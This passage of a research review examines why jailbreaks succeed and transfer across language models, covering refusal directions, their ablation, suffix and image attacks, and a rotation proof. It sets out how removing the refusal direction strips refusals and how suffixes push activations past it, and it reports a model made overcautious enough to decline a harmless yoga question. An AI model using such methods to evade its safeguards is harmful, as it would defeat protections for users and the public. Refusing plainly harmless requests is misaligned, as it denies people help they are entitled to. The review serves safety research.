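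Sharing only the starting values or only the data order made no detectable difference. The intervals for both results are narrow, about 0.008 either way, but they account only for variation in the choice of prompts. When the team recalculated the results leaving out one base model at a time, the standard errors were 0.04 to 0.05. Neither factor is therefore likely to explain most of the gap, but either could explain a modest part of it.

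These results suggest that the inputs a model fails on depend on the particular training run and not on its seed, although changing the seed is one way to get a different run. Failures agree closely only when models start from the same finished parameters, as two post-trained copies of one base model do. Two runs from one seed share only their initial parameters and the order of the data.

When Chang and colleagues repeated only the post-training, small computational differences had no detectable effect on which prompts the models failed on, but over a full pretraining run such differences were enough to change those prompts. They settled on this interpretation after seeing the first repeat rather than predicting it, but the second repeat gave nearly the same result. All the reruns used the same data recipe.

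### Whether the judge creates the gap

Models from the same run tend to give very similar answers, so shared judge errors could raise their correlation and create the gap.

The human labels described earlier cover three answers from each of four models to 100 prompts. The models form two same-run pairs and four same-data pairs. With human labels, the average correlation is 0.635 for same-run pairs and 0.479 for same-data pairs, a difference of 0.156 (interval 0.036 to 0.294). The judge's labels on the same answers give a difference of 0.203. These correlations are lower than those in the main results because they use only three answers per prompt and are not corrected for noise.

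The interval from the human labels excludes zero, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the test is small, and the judge could be inflating the difference by as much as 0.157, which is as large as the difference measured from the human labels. For the 50 WildJailbreak prompts alone, the interval from the human labels includes zero. One of the two labellers had registered the study's predictions, though neither could see which model had given an answer. The difference is 0.144 using one labeller's labels and 0.124 using the other's.

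The judge overcounts failures, but correcting for this lowers the gap only from 0.173 to 0.168. However, the correction uses one factor for each of the two prompt sources, so it can't remove errors specific to individual prompts. Replacing the judge with Qwen3Guard reduces the gap to 0.145, mainly because same-data pairs then agree more.

### Small models from one family

The gap also appears in smaller models. It is 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The team had predicted that the gap would shrink steadily as models grew, but the gaps at the two smallest sizes are too close to tell apart.

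The trend also depends on what counts as a failure. If we count only harmful answers, rather than everything that is not a refusal, the gap grows with model size, from 0.064 at 150 million parameters to 0.165 at a billion. The smallest models may show little difference because they rarely refuse. Because the trends go in opposite directions, we can't use these results to estimate the gap in much larger assistants.

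Testing larger models directly would take a lot of computation, because it requires several complete pretraining runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting values. Each run took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

All 150 models also share one basic design and one post-training procedure, which stops before reinforcement learning. The 0.984 for same-run pairs depends on this uniformity, because the models in each pair differ only in the order of their post-training examples. Models that share a base model can have much less similar failures after different post-training. This happened with the Llama 2 models in the suffix study, and again when the team changed the safety data.

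### Other random variation in refusals

Earlier studies of randomness in refusals varied other stages. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much a single model's decisions change when it answers the same request again. Four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 plain harmful requests 20 times each, at four temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens). A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. On average, 24.9 per cent of requests received more than one label.

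This figure can make refusals sound less stable than they are. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of complying with a request, there is a 64 per cent chance that 20 answers will include both a refusal and a compliance. When a request was counted as unstable only if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label, 10.2 per cent of requests were unstable. In one model examined more closely, unstable requests were concentrated where the harm is debatable, and 89 per cent of copyright-related requests were unstable.

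The judge also accounts for some of the changes. At the lowest temperature, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled the identical answers differently for 9 of those requests.

Variation of this kind can't explain the gap between runs, because Chang and colleagues corrected their correlations for it.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and tested each version on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another, though random sampling of the answers contributed to the difference. These overall rates don't show whether the seed changed which requests the model fulfilled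 or only how many.

The fine-tuning seed also affects accuracy much more on some ordinary language tasks than on others. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance in accuracy of 18.22 across five seeds on one task and 0.07 on another.

Chang and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of BERT, an older kind of language model, that seems to show the opposite. In that study, changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement about individual answers than changing the fine-tuning seed did. But the two studies used different kinds of fine-tuning. Adapting BERT to a task normally adds an output layer with random starting values, so the seed affects more than the order of the examples. In the jailbreak study, post-training adds no parameters and the seed changes only the order, so it has less room to make two models differ.

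## How does a model represent refusal, and what makes an input get past it?

Separate training runs on the same data produce models that fail on partly different prompts. To explain why, we need some idea of how a single model refuses. Researchers have studied this through the network's activations, and most of this work starts from one simple calculation.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded activations at the tokens that the chat template adds after each request, where the network has processed the whole request but hasn't started to answer. For a given layer and token, the refusal direction r is:

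r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

The projection of an activation x is how far x lies along this direction. To compute it, we divide r by its length to get a vector r̂ of length 1, then multiply the matching numbers in x and r̂ and add up the products to get x · r̂.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two harmful requests have the activations (5, 4) and (3, 6), and two harmless ones have (2, 0) and (0, 2). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The projection of the harmful average onto r̂ is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and that of the harmless average is 1.4.

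To test whether refusal depends on this direction, the team changed the activations while the model ran. Ablation removes the direction:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

A new harmful request at (5, 5) has a projection of 7. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8), or (4.2, 5.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The projection is now 0, as it is for every other prompt after ablation, so later layers can no longer use this direction to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The opposite test adds r to a harmless request. The request at (2, 0) moves to (5, 4), where one of the harmful requests was in this example.

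Each combination of layer and token gives a different candidate for r. For each model, Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that best removed refusal when ablated and best produced it when added, while having little other effect on the model. They tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse through preference optimisation and others through fine-tuning alone.

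The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction made the models refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

Changing a model's activations along one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off in all 13 models. This doesn't show what the direction represents, and Arditi and colleagues accept that it could stand for something like harm or danger. It also doesn't rule out other routes to refusal in the network. The team chose the direction because it worked, and they removed it at every layer and every token, which is a much more drastic change than a prompt can make.

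### Refusal cones

An average over prompts can pick up other differences between harmful and harmless requests, such as their topics. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead. They adjusted random vectors until adding more of a vector made refusal steadily more likely and ablating it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

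These directions had fewer side effects. Ablating the averaged direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the new one lowered it only to 56.7. The averaged direction therefore seems to carry some information that the model uses for things other than refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole sets of directions that control refusal, called refusal cones. In a refusal cone, several perpendicular directions can be mixed in any non-negative amounts, and every mixture controls refusal. For instance, if b₁ and b₂ define a two-dimensional cone, then b₁, b₂ and 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ all control refusal. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested.

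Each cone was tested by ablating 256 directions drawn from it at random. In cones with more dimensions, more of these directions had little effect, especially in small models. Results for Gemma 2 2B were markedly worse when the cone had more than four dimensions. Larger models may support larger cones because their activations contain more numbers, with 5,120 in Qwen 2.5 14B and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

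Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can mix them. When the team ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also weakened in later layers. They then set a stricter test: ablating either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to passing and still controlled refusal, though each new one was less effective than the last. Ablating more of them together removed more refusals, and in Gemma 2 2B, ablating four worked better than ablating the averaged direction alone.

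This is strong evidence that refusal depends on more than the averaged direction. If it didn't, ablating something that leaves that direction intact should make little difference. It's less clear how many of the other directions matter when nobody is intervening, because the search accepts any direction that changes refusal when manipulated. All the searches also aimed at the same target answers, which the team had produced using the averaged direction. But text can affect at least one of the independent directions, since suffixes optimised partly to lower it succeeded 36 per cent of the time.

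### Eleven reasons to decline

Chat models also decline requests that aren't dangerous, such as questions that are missing information or ask about the model's childhood. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Six concern safety, content policy or professional advice, two concern things the model can't do, and two concern incomplete or unanswerable requests. The eleventh covers harmless requests that models wrongly refuse because the requests look harmful.

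The team compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values in Gemma 2 9B were 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions almost always have a cosine close to 0, so the typical values show that the categories share a good deal. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to the rest.

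Adding any of these directions had much the same effect on refusal rates. In Gemma 2 9B, at the reported strength, every direction produced refusals on at least 92 per cent of the prompts that should be refused and at least 93 per cent of the benign ones. Rates this high can hide differences between directions, but the two rates also rose together at lower strengths. The wording of the refusals did differ. One direction led the model to stress that it isn't human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced moral judgements or legal warnings.

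Ablation showed clearer differences between the directions. Joad and colleagues also computed one direction from prompts in all 11 categories. Ablating it removed 87 per cent of refusals in Qwen 7B, about 70 per cent in Llama 3 8B and 81 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. Most directions computed from a single category removed far fewer, and in Gemma 2 none removed more than 14 per cent.

Simple geometry could explain this. Suppose all 11 directions have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.5. Each direction is then the sum of a part common to all 11 and a perpendicular part of its own, and each part has half of the squared length. Ablating one category's direction leaves 71 per cent of the length of the common part. Ablating the average of all 11 leaves only 29 per cent, because the individual parts mostly cancel in the average. The real cosines vary, so these figures are only illustrative, but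 they show how 11 quite different directions could share one effective control.

The same reasoning helps explain why Arditi and colleagues had much more success with a single direction in two of the same models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Their harmful requests came from four datasets, so their direction is probably closer to the pooled direction than to any single category's. But this explanation is incomplete. Joad and colleagues also report that ablating their general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that ablating it removed only 2 to 14 per cent of refusals on the mixed test set.

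The team also broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, many of which a person can interpret. A small group of features was active across most kinds of refusal, and many others were active in only one or a few. The analysis covers only the token just before the answer, so it may miss differences that exist while the model is still processing the request.

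### Harmfulness and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that chat models refuse much less often when the template tokens after the request are missing. The model processes the same harmful words either way, so something needed for refusal must often form at those later tokens.

Zhao and colleagues compared a model's activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. The informative cases were plain requests that the model handled wrongly, either harmful ones it answered or harmless ones it refused. At the end of the request, activations for the harmful requests it answered were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for harmless requests it had also answered. The activations therefore grouped by harmfulness at the earlier token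 and by whether the model would answer or refuse at the later one.

The team therefore defined a harmfulness direction from the earlier token and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine between them is only about 0.1. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues similarly found that the directions for the decision to answer and the judgement of safety are nearly perpendicular.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can make the model refuse, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", whereas a direction that only produced refusal words would have favored "No". Adding the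 refusal direction left the answer at "No".

In this test, the harmfulness result is more convincing than the refusal result. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but it is also a refusal-like word, so the refusal direction could produce it even if it also changed the model's judgement of harm. A commenter on the team's forum summary raised the related concern that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The team replied that the direction may simply produce refusal words, and agreed that the difference needs further study.

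A harmfulness direction can also track a prompt's wording rather than its harmfulness. In 71 of the 75 base models that Chang and colleagues post-trained, readings along the direction mostly reflected which token the request ended with. An exploratory forum report, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, warns that such directions can rely on vocabulary or sentence structure and look accurate until someone tests them on different prompts. These problems weaken claims based only on how prompts group together, but they don't invalidate the question test, in which the direction changed the model's answer.

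### Refusal in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and later tokens depend on that text. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested how this affects refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They pushed the model's activations away from refusal while controlling the reasoning text in its context. Without intervention, the model refused all 100 test requests.

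| Activations | Written reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Original | 39% |
| Pushed away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Rewritten during the push | 94% |
| Unchanged | Rewritten during an earlier push | 48% |

The original reasoning appears to restore some of the refusal that the push removes, since taking the reasoning away raised compliance from 39 to 70 per cent. The last row shows that reasoning can also weaken refusal. Reasoning written under the push led the model to answer almost half of the requests even though its activations were no longer being altered.

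Yang and colleagues conclude that both the activations and the text carry refusal, but they tested only one model and did not establish which parts of the reasoning matter. Their comparison with ordinary chat models is also uneven, because they shifted the activations at a single layer, while the ablations in the 2024 work removed the refusal direction at every layer.

### Where the accounts fit together

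Most of these findings are compatible if refusal has several stages. A model could detect harmfulness by the end of the request, combine this with other reasons to decline, and pass the result to a smaller set of directions that control the answer. Intervening on those later directions would appear to have simple effects even if the earlier stages were complicated. In a reasoning model, the reasoning it writes would also feed back into these stages before the final answer.

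The accounts still conflict over how small that final set is. Categories of refusal can't explain the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, because they all came from the same harmful requests. The accounts also disagree somewhat about whether harmfulness or refusal directions vary more. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions differ between kinds of risk while refusal directions are more consistent, but Joad and colleagues found quite different refusal directions, perhaps partly because many of their categories have nothing to do with harm.

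These findings don't show whether two separately trained models would represent refusal in the same way, but they suggest what to measure when a particular input gets past one of them.

### What a suffix does to the activations

Arditi and colleagues studied one optimised suffix in the smallest Qwen model. They gave the model 128 harmful requests that it normally refused, each alone, with the suffix, and with random text of the same length. Activations at the last token stayed closely aligned with the refusal direction when the added text was random, but with the suffix the alignment fell to about the level seen with harmless requests.

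They then looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally took information from the harmful request. When the suffix was present, they took it mainly from the suffix, and their contribution to refusal dropped. This plausibly explains how one suffix works on one model, but other attacks may work differently.

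A much larger analysis covers four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues optimised 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 in total, and tried every suffix on the 99 requests it had not been made for. That gives 990,000 combinations per model. They related success to three quantities:

- **Initial alignment** is the projection of the plain request onto the refusal direction.
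- **Push** is how much the suffix reduces that projection.
- **Sideways shift** is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction.

In the earlier example, the new harmful request at (5, 5) has an initial alignment of 7 with the refusal direction. If a suffix moves it to (4, 1), its alignment falls to 3.2, so the push is 3.8. The whole movement is (−1, −4). Subtracting the part along the refusal direction leaves (1.28, −0.96), so the sideways shift is the length of that vector, 1.6.

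The team used logistic regression, which models the odds of success. The table shows how much the logarithm of the odds changes when a quantity increases by one standard deviation, first with each quantity in a separate regression and then with all three together. Values marked "ns" are not significantly different from zero.

| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
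| Initial alignment, alone | 0.31 (ns) | −1.54 | 0.08 (ns) | 0.07 (ns) |
| Push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Sideways shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Initial alignment, together | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (ns) |
| Push, together | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Sideways shift, together | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Push is the only quantity that clearly helps the suffix in every model and in both kinds of regression, but the size of its effect varies a lot. By the single-quantity results, one standard deviation more push would raise a combination's chance of success from 10 per cent to about 29 per cent in Llama 3.2 and about 80 per cent in Llama 2.

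Initial alignment matters in three models once the regression also includes push, and in Vicuna it has the largest effect of the three quantities. This makes sense because a request that starts further along the refusal direction needs a larger push to reach the same point. With a push of 3.8, a request that starts at 7 ends at 3.2, but one that starts at 5 ends at 1.2, below the harmless average in the example. If suffixes tend to push high-starting requests further, a regression on initial alignment alone would hide the protection that a high start gives.

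After accounting for push, a larger sideways shift makes success slightly more likely in Qwen and Llama 3.2 and slightly less likely in Vicuna and Llama 2. Sideways shift measures only how far the activation moved, not where it went, so it could combine changes that help an input succeed with changes that hinder it.

Together, the three quantities and their interactions explain 69 per cent of the variance in Qwen, 59 per cent in Llama 2, 50 per cent in Vicuna and 19 per cent in Llama 3.2. Other factors must account for most of what makes a suffix succeed on Llama 3.2. Similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was made for and the one it was tried on is unlikely to be a major one, since it explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in each of the four models.

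The role of push is also less surprising than the figures make it seem. Push is measured after the model has processed the suffix and just before it answers, along a direction chosen because it controls refusal. A large push is therefore almost the same as the model not refusing. Measuring it helps locate the failure but doesn't show which features of the suffix caused it.

To test transfer between models, the team tried suffixes from Llama 3.2 on Qwen and the reverse. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to break, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. For suffixes moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the three quantities had effects similar to those within Qwen. Too few of Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2 to detect any effect.

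### Do different jailbreaks work in the same way?

Jailbreaks that look nothing alike, such as an optimised suffix and a persona, could still have the same effect inside the model. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested this with 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well on a model, they calculated a jailbreak vector, the average difference between the model's activations for a request with the jailbreak and without it. Most pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6.

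The team then subtracted each vector from the activations on successful jailbreaks of all types. For every vector in all four models, the average success rate across types fell from 100 per cent to 14 per cent or less. In Qwen 1.5 14B, almost none of the jailbreaks still worked. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57 to 71 per cent working, and some of the apparent failures were just broken answers. Even the vector for optimised suffixes blocked jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

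These results show that different jailbreaks have something in common, but it may be only the last step. If every successful jailbreak lowers the signal for refusal, subtracting any jailbreak vector will raise that signal again, even if the jailbreaks lowered it in quite different ways. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery also looked for a common cause in how strongly the activations signalled harm. Effective jailbreaks lowered this signal in most of the models, but the size of the drop was not clearly related to how well a jailbreak worked.

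Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) came to a nearly opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes on five models. These probes were small classifiers that used a model's activations at the last prompt token to predict whether a jailbreak would work. On methods seen in training, they were over 80 per cent accurate for three models and at least 70 per cent for the other two, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

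But accuracy dropped when Kirch and colleagues left one method out of the training data and tested the probe on that method. Averaged over the methods left out, accuracy was between 41 and 64 per cent for four of the models. It stayed between 74 and 79 per cent for Ministral 8B, which they describe as having no explicit safety training. They infer that different methods exploit different features of a prompt.

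Low accuracy on a new method doesn't quite prove this. A probe learns a cutoff as well as a pattern, and a new kind of prompt could shift all the readings to one side of the cutoff. The probe could then be wrong about most prompts while still ranking them in the right order. Kirch and colleagues say that universal features may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

They also argue that the relevant features are non-linear, meaning that no single direction captures them. Their best evidence comes from using the probes to alter activations. The models complied with 21 per cent of plain harmful requests without a defence, 15 per cent with a defence guided by a linear probe and 5 per cent with one guided by a small neural network. However, a second kind of non-linear probe did only slightly better than the linear one, at 13 per cent, so the advantage may come from one type of probe rather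 than from non-linear features in general.

Both findings can be right if different inputs reach the same final step in different ways. *HARC* (2026) offers some support for this. While a model processes the prompt, some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction and others suppress the harmfulness direction, and *HARC* reports that different classes of attack occupy separate regions when plotted on these two measures. It also reports that the model continues to recognize harm while it writes its answer. This would explain why Arditi and colleagues saw the refusal signal fall when a suffix was added, even though Zou, Phan and colleagues had found in *Representation Engineering* (2023) that Vicuna's activations still separated harmful from harmless requests during successful jailbreaks.

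The two accounts lead to different expectations about which failures models share. Suppose a model complies whenever a request's projection falls below 3, and that a persona lowers the projection by 3 and a cipher by 5. A request that starts at 7 falls to 4 inside the persona, so the model refuses it, and to 2 inside the cipher, so the model answers it. A stronger model might comply only below 1.5 and refuse both. If wrappers had the same effects in every model, any prompt that broke the stronger model would also break the weaker one.

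Failures matched less closely in the retraining study, where models with similar overall failure rates failed on partly different prompts. Jailbreaks could still share a final step inside each model, but the same wrapper would have to affect that step differently in different models. If classes of jailbreak rely on separate features, we would expect agreement between models to vary by class. Two models might share a weakness to personas but not to ciphers, and we could infer little about one class from a test of the other.

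Push can also depend on the pairing of a wrapper with a request, since Ball, Hasrati and colleagues calculate it separately for each combination. If training runs differ mainly in the effects of these pairings, that would explain why runs on the same data in the retraining study agreed much less once the general effects of templates and requests were removed.

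## Can different internal coordinates alone make failures differ?

Two training runs could learn to refuse in exactly the same way but store what they learned differently. One model might mark a harmful request with a large first number in its activations, while another spreads the same signal over thousands of numbers. The two models would then hold the same information in different coordinates. Perhaps the models in the retraining study differ only in their coordinates, and that is why a jailbreak works on one and not on another.

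*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (first published in 2025 and revised under this title in 2026) gives a short proof that, for ordinary text, different internal coordinates alone cannot make failures differ. The proof depends on where an attack makes its change. An input-space attack changes something any model can receive, such as the words of a prompt. A representation-space attack changes a model's internal vectors directly, as researchers do when they add or ablate the refusal direction.

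An attack that changes the input counts as an input-space attack even if it chooses the change by its effect on a hidden layer. Some attacks on image classifiers work this way, and *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* reports that many of them transfer extremely well.

### The derivation

Suppose model A turns an input x into a score:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the activation at some layer, which can depend on x in any way. The readout w is a fixed vector, and the dot is a dot product, as in the projection formula. Suppose the model complies when the score is positive and refuses otherwise.

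Now build model B by applying the same rotation, Q, to every activation and to the readout. B's activation is Qφ(x) and its readout is Qw. Rotating two vectors together changes neither their lengths nor the angle between them, so the score stays the same:

Qw · Qφ(x) = w · φ(x)

This holds for every input, so the two models fail on exactly the same prompts. If rewording a request raises A's score from −2 to 5, it also raises B's from −2 to 5.

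A change made directly to the activation can affect the two models differently. Adding a vector d changes A's score by w · d but B's by Qw · d. For a given length of d, the most damaging choice for A points along w. This choice changes B's score by the change in A's score multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and Qw.

An invented example in two dimensions uses a rotation of 90 degrees, which turns (a, b) into (−b, a):

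| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) |
| Activation for a plain harmful request | (1, −2) | (2, 1) |
| **Score** | **−2, refuses** | **−2, refuses** |
| Activation for the reworded request | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| **Score** | **5, complies** | **5, complies** |
| Plain request with (0.8, 0.6) added to the activation | (1.8, −1.4) | (2.8, 1.6) |
| **Score** | **3, complies** | **−2, refuses** |

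The added vector raises A's score by 5 and leaves B's unchanged. B has the same weakness, but in its coordinates the vector that exploits it is (−0.6, 0.8). If the rotation had been 45 degrees, 71 per cent of the effect would have carried over to B. If it had been 180 degrees, the attack would have made B more likely to refuse.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and a random rotation in that many dimensions almost always leaves w and Qw nearly perpendicular. In H dimensions, the share of an attack's effect that carries over from A to B is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages zero. Its average absolute value is about √(2 ÷ (πH)), or 0.012 for H = 4,096. An attack that moves A's score by 5 would therefore typically move B's by 0.06, half the time in the wrong direction. The chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below three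 in a billion.

### Does the proof apply to real language models?

Language models can be rotated in this way. The compression method in *SliceGPT* (2024) relies on the fact that the next component can undo a rotation of the activations without changing the result. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a suitably rotated model gives the same outputs as the original for every sequence of tokens. A rotated copy of a chat assistant would therefore have the same vulnerability profile as the original, although a refusal direction copied from one to the other would be almost useless.

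There is some reason to expect separately trained models to have unrelated coordinates, although the models are not rotated copies of one another. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out that, with the usual random starting values, rotating the activations does not change the distribution of training paths, so gradient descent has no preferred rotation. This argument is only approximate for language models, because developers normally train them with optimisers that scale each parameter separately.

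Experiments on small image networks support this idea. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes networks with an encoder, which compresses an image into a vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that vector. The same network was trained with five seeds. Joining an encoder from one run to a decoder from another produced the wrong images. When the networks instead represented each image by its similarity to a set of reference examples, the mixed pairs worked almost as well as the originals, with errors 5 to 35 times lower than before.

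Rotation doesn't account for all the differences between networks, though. *From Bricks to Bridges* (2023) found that no single kind of transformation could match up the internal representations of networks trained from different starting values.

### Attacks on image classifiers and continuous prompts

The first tests of the proof used image classifiers with the same design but different seeds. Attacks on the image itself worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the one they were built on, or slightly less well. Attacks on hidden layers were just as successful on the original classifier but failed on the others, whichever layer was attacked. The first result fits *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), which found that different classifiers have nearly the same boundaries between categories.

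For language models, the team used continuous prompts, which are series of vectors that replace the vectors for ordinary tokens. Training can set these vectors to any values, so they usually match no word and can't be typed into a chat window. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) had already noted that there is no reason for a vector's position in one model to mean the same thing in another.

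The team trained continuous prompts to make eight models comply with harmful requests. A prompt made for one model fits only models whose vectors have the same length, so the team tested transfer within three groups of matching length. The attacks overwhelmingly failed to transfer. They also often failed on their source model, depending on the random start, and the team accepts that this limits what the language model results can show. An attack that barely works on its source is a poor test of transfer, which was also a problem with the Llama 2 suffixes.

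A second set of models provides a better comparison. The team fine-tuned one 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave 13 closely related models. Continuous prompts transferred consistently among these, and many worked as well on the target model as on the source. Success on the source was just as erratic as it was with the unrelated models, so unstable prompt training alone can't explain why prompts failed to transfer between those.

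The team compared activations in both sets of models using two measures. The first, the average cosine between two models' activations for the same text, depends on the coordinates. The second, centred kernel alignment, compares how each model arranges a set of texts relative to one another, so a rotation doesn't affect it.

| | Same coordinates (average cosine) | Same arrangement (kernel alignment) |
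|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from one model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 |
| Developed independently | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Some independent models thus appear to arrange texts almost identically in unrelated coordinates, like A and B in the example. Others score 0.4, so they must differ by more than a rotation. The high scores may overstate the similarity. They come from only 100 texts, and the published formula does not first subtract the average activation, so any large component common to all texts would push the score towards 1.

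### How much of a failed transfer is due to coordinates?

If different coordinates were the only reason a continuous prompt failed on another model, translating it into that model's coordinates should make it work as well as it did originally. Wu, Wu and Mou (2023) tried this with harmless prompts in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*. Each prompt got a model to fill in one of 41 types of fact, such as a person's place of birth. The models were BERT and RoBERTa, which are older language models whose base versions use vectors of equal length.

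To translate a prompt, Wu and colleagues measured how similar each of its vectors was to the vectors of several thousand tokens in both models' vocabularies. They then searched the target model for vectors with the same pattern of similarities. The table shows the share of facts the target model got right.

| Prompt used on the target | BERT to RoBERTa | RoBERTa to BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Copied directly | 0.1% | 0.1% |
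| Translated | 17.7% | 31.3% |
| Trained on the target itself | 46.2% | 50.6% |

Translation recovered 38 per cent of the possible accuracy in one direction and 62 per cent in the other. Wu and colleagues lost very little accuracy when they translated prompts out of a model and back into the same model, scoring 45.2 per cent for RoBERTa and 49.8 per cent for BERT. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from differences between the models that matching these similarities can't remove.

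Prompts from the larger versions of both models mostly transferred worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that many prompts perform a task equally well on a large model, so training may settle on one that depends on that model's peculiarities. This dependence resembles the overfitting of optimised suffixes and would limit transfer even between models with perfectly matched coordinates.

### Image jailbreaks

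Many assistants accept images as well as text. In a common design, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts these into vectors that the language model can process alongside word vectors. An attacker can search for an image that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 such models. Every image they optimised on a single model jailbroke that model but no other, even when another model shared its vision encoder or language model. Images optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

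Attack images transferred only between near-copies of a model. When two models had the same starting values and one was trained on extra data, an image made for the first raised the second's score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the first. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image made for a model after one pass through its data scored 87.5 per cent at that point, but only about 40 per cent after three passes. Without any attack, the model scored about 30 per cent after three passes. Images optimised on eight models closely related to a target transferred to it almost perfectly, with one exception.

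The exception was a model whose projector was trained alone before joint training with the language model. No image transferred to it from models that skipped this step, even though all started with identical parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues took this as a strong sign that the link between vision and language matters for transfer.

A follow-up to the proof, by the same team, compared vision-language models that shared a language model. Their vectors for an image were dissimilar just after the projector but very similar by the last layer. Attacks did transfer when the team optimised the vectors after the projector instead of the image. All eight of the team's searches for text suffixes on vision-language models also produced suffixes that worked on other models.

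That last result seems to conflict with the suffix study by Meade and colleagues, but the vision-language models may be easier targets. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that building a vision-language model can accidentally remove some of the language model's safety training. The contrast between text and images is still informative because both were tried on the same family of models.

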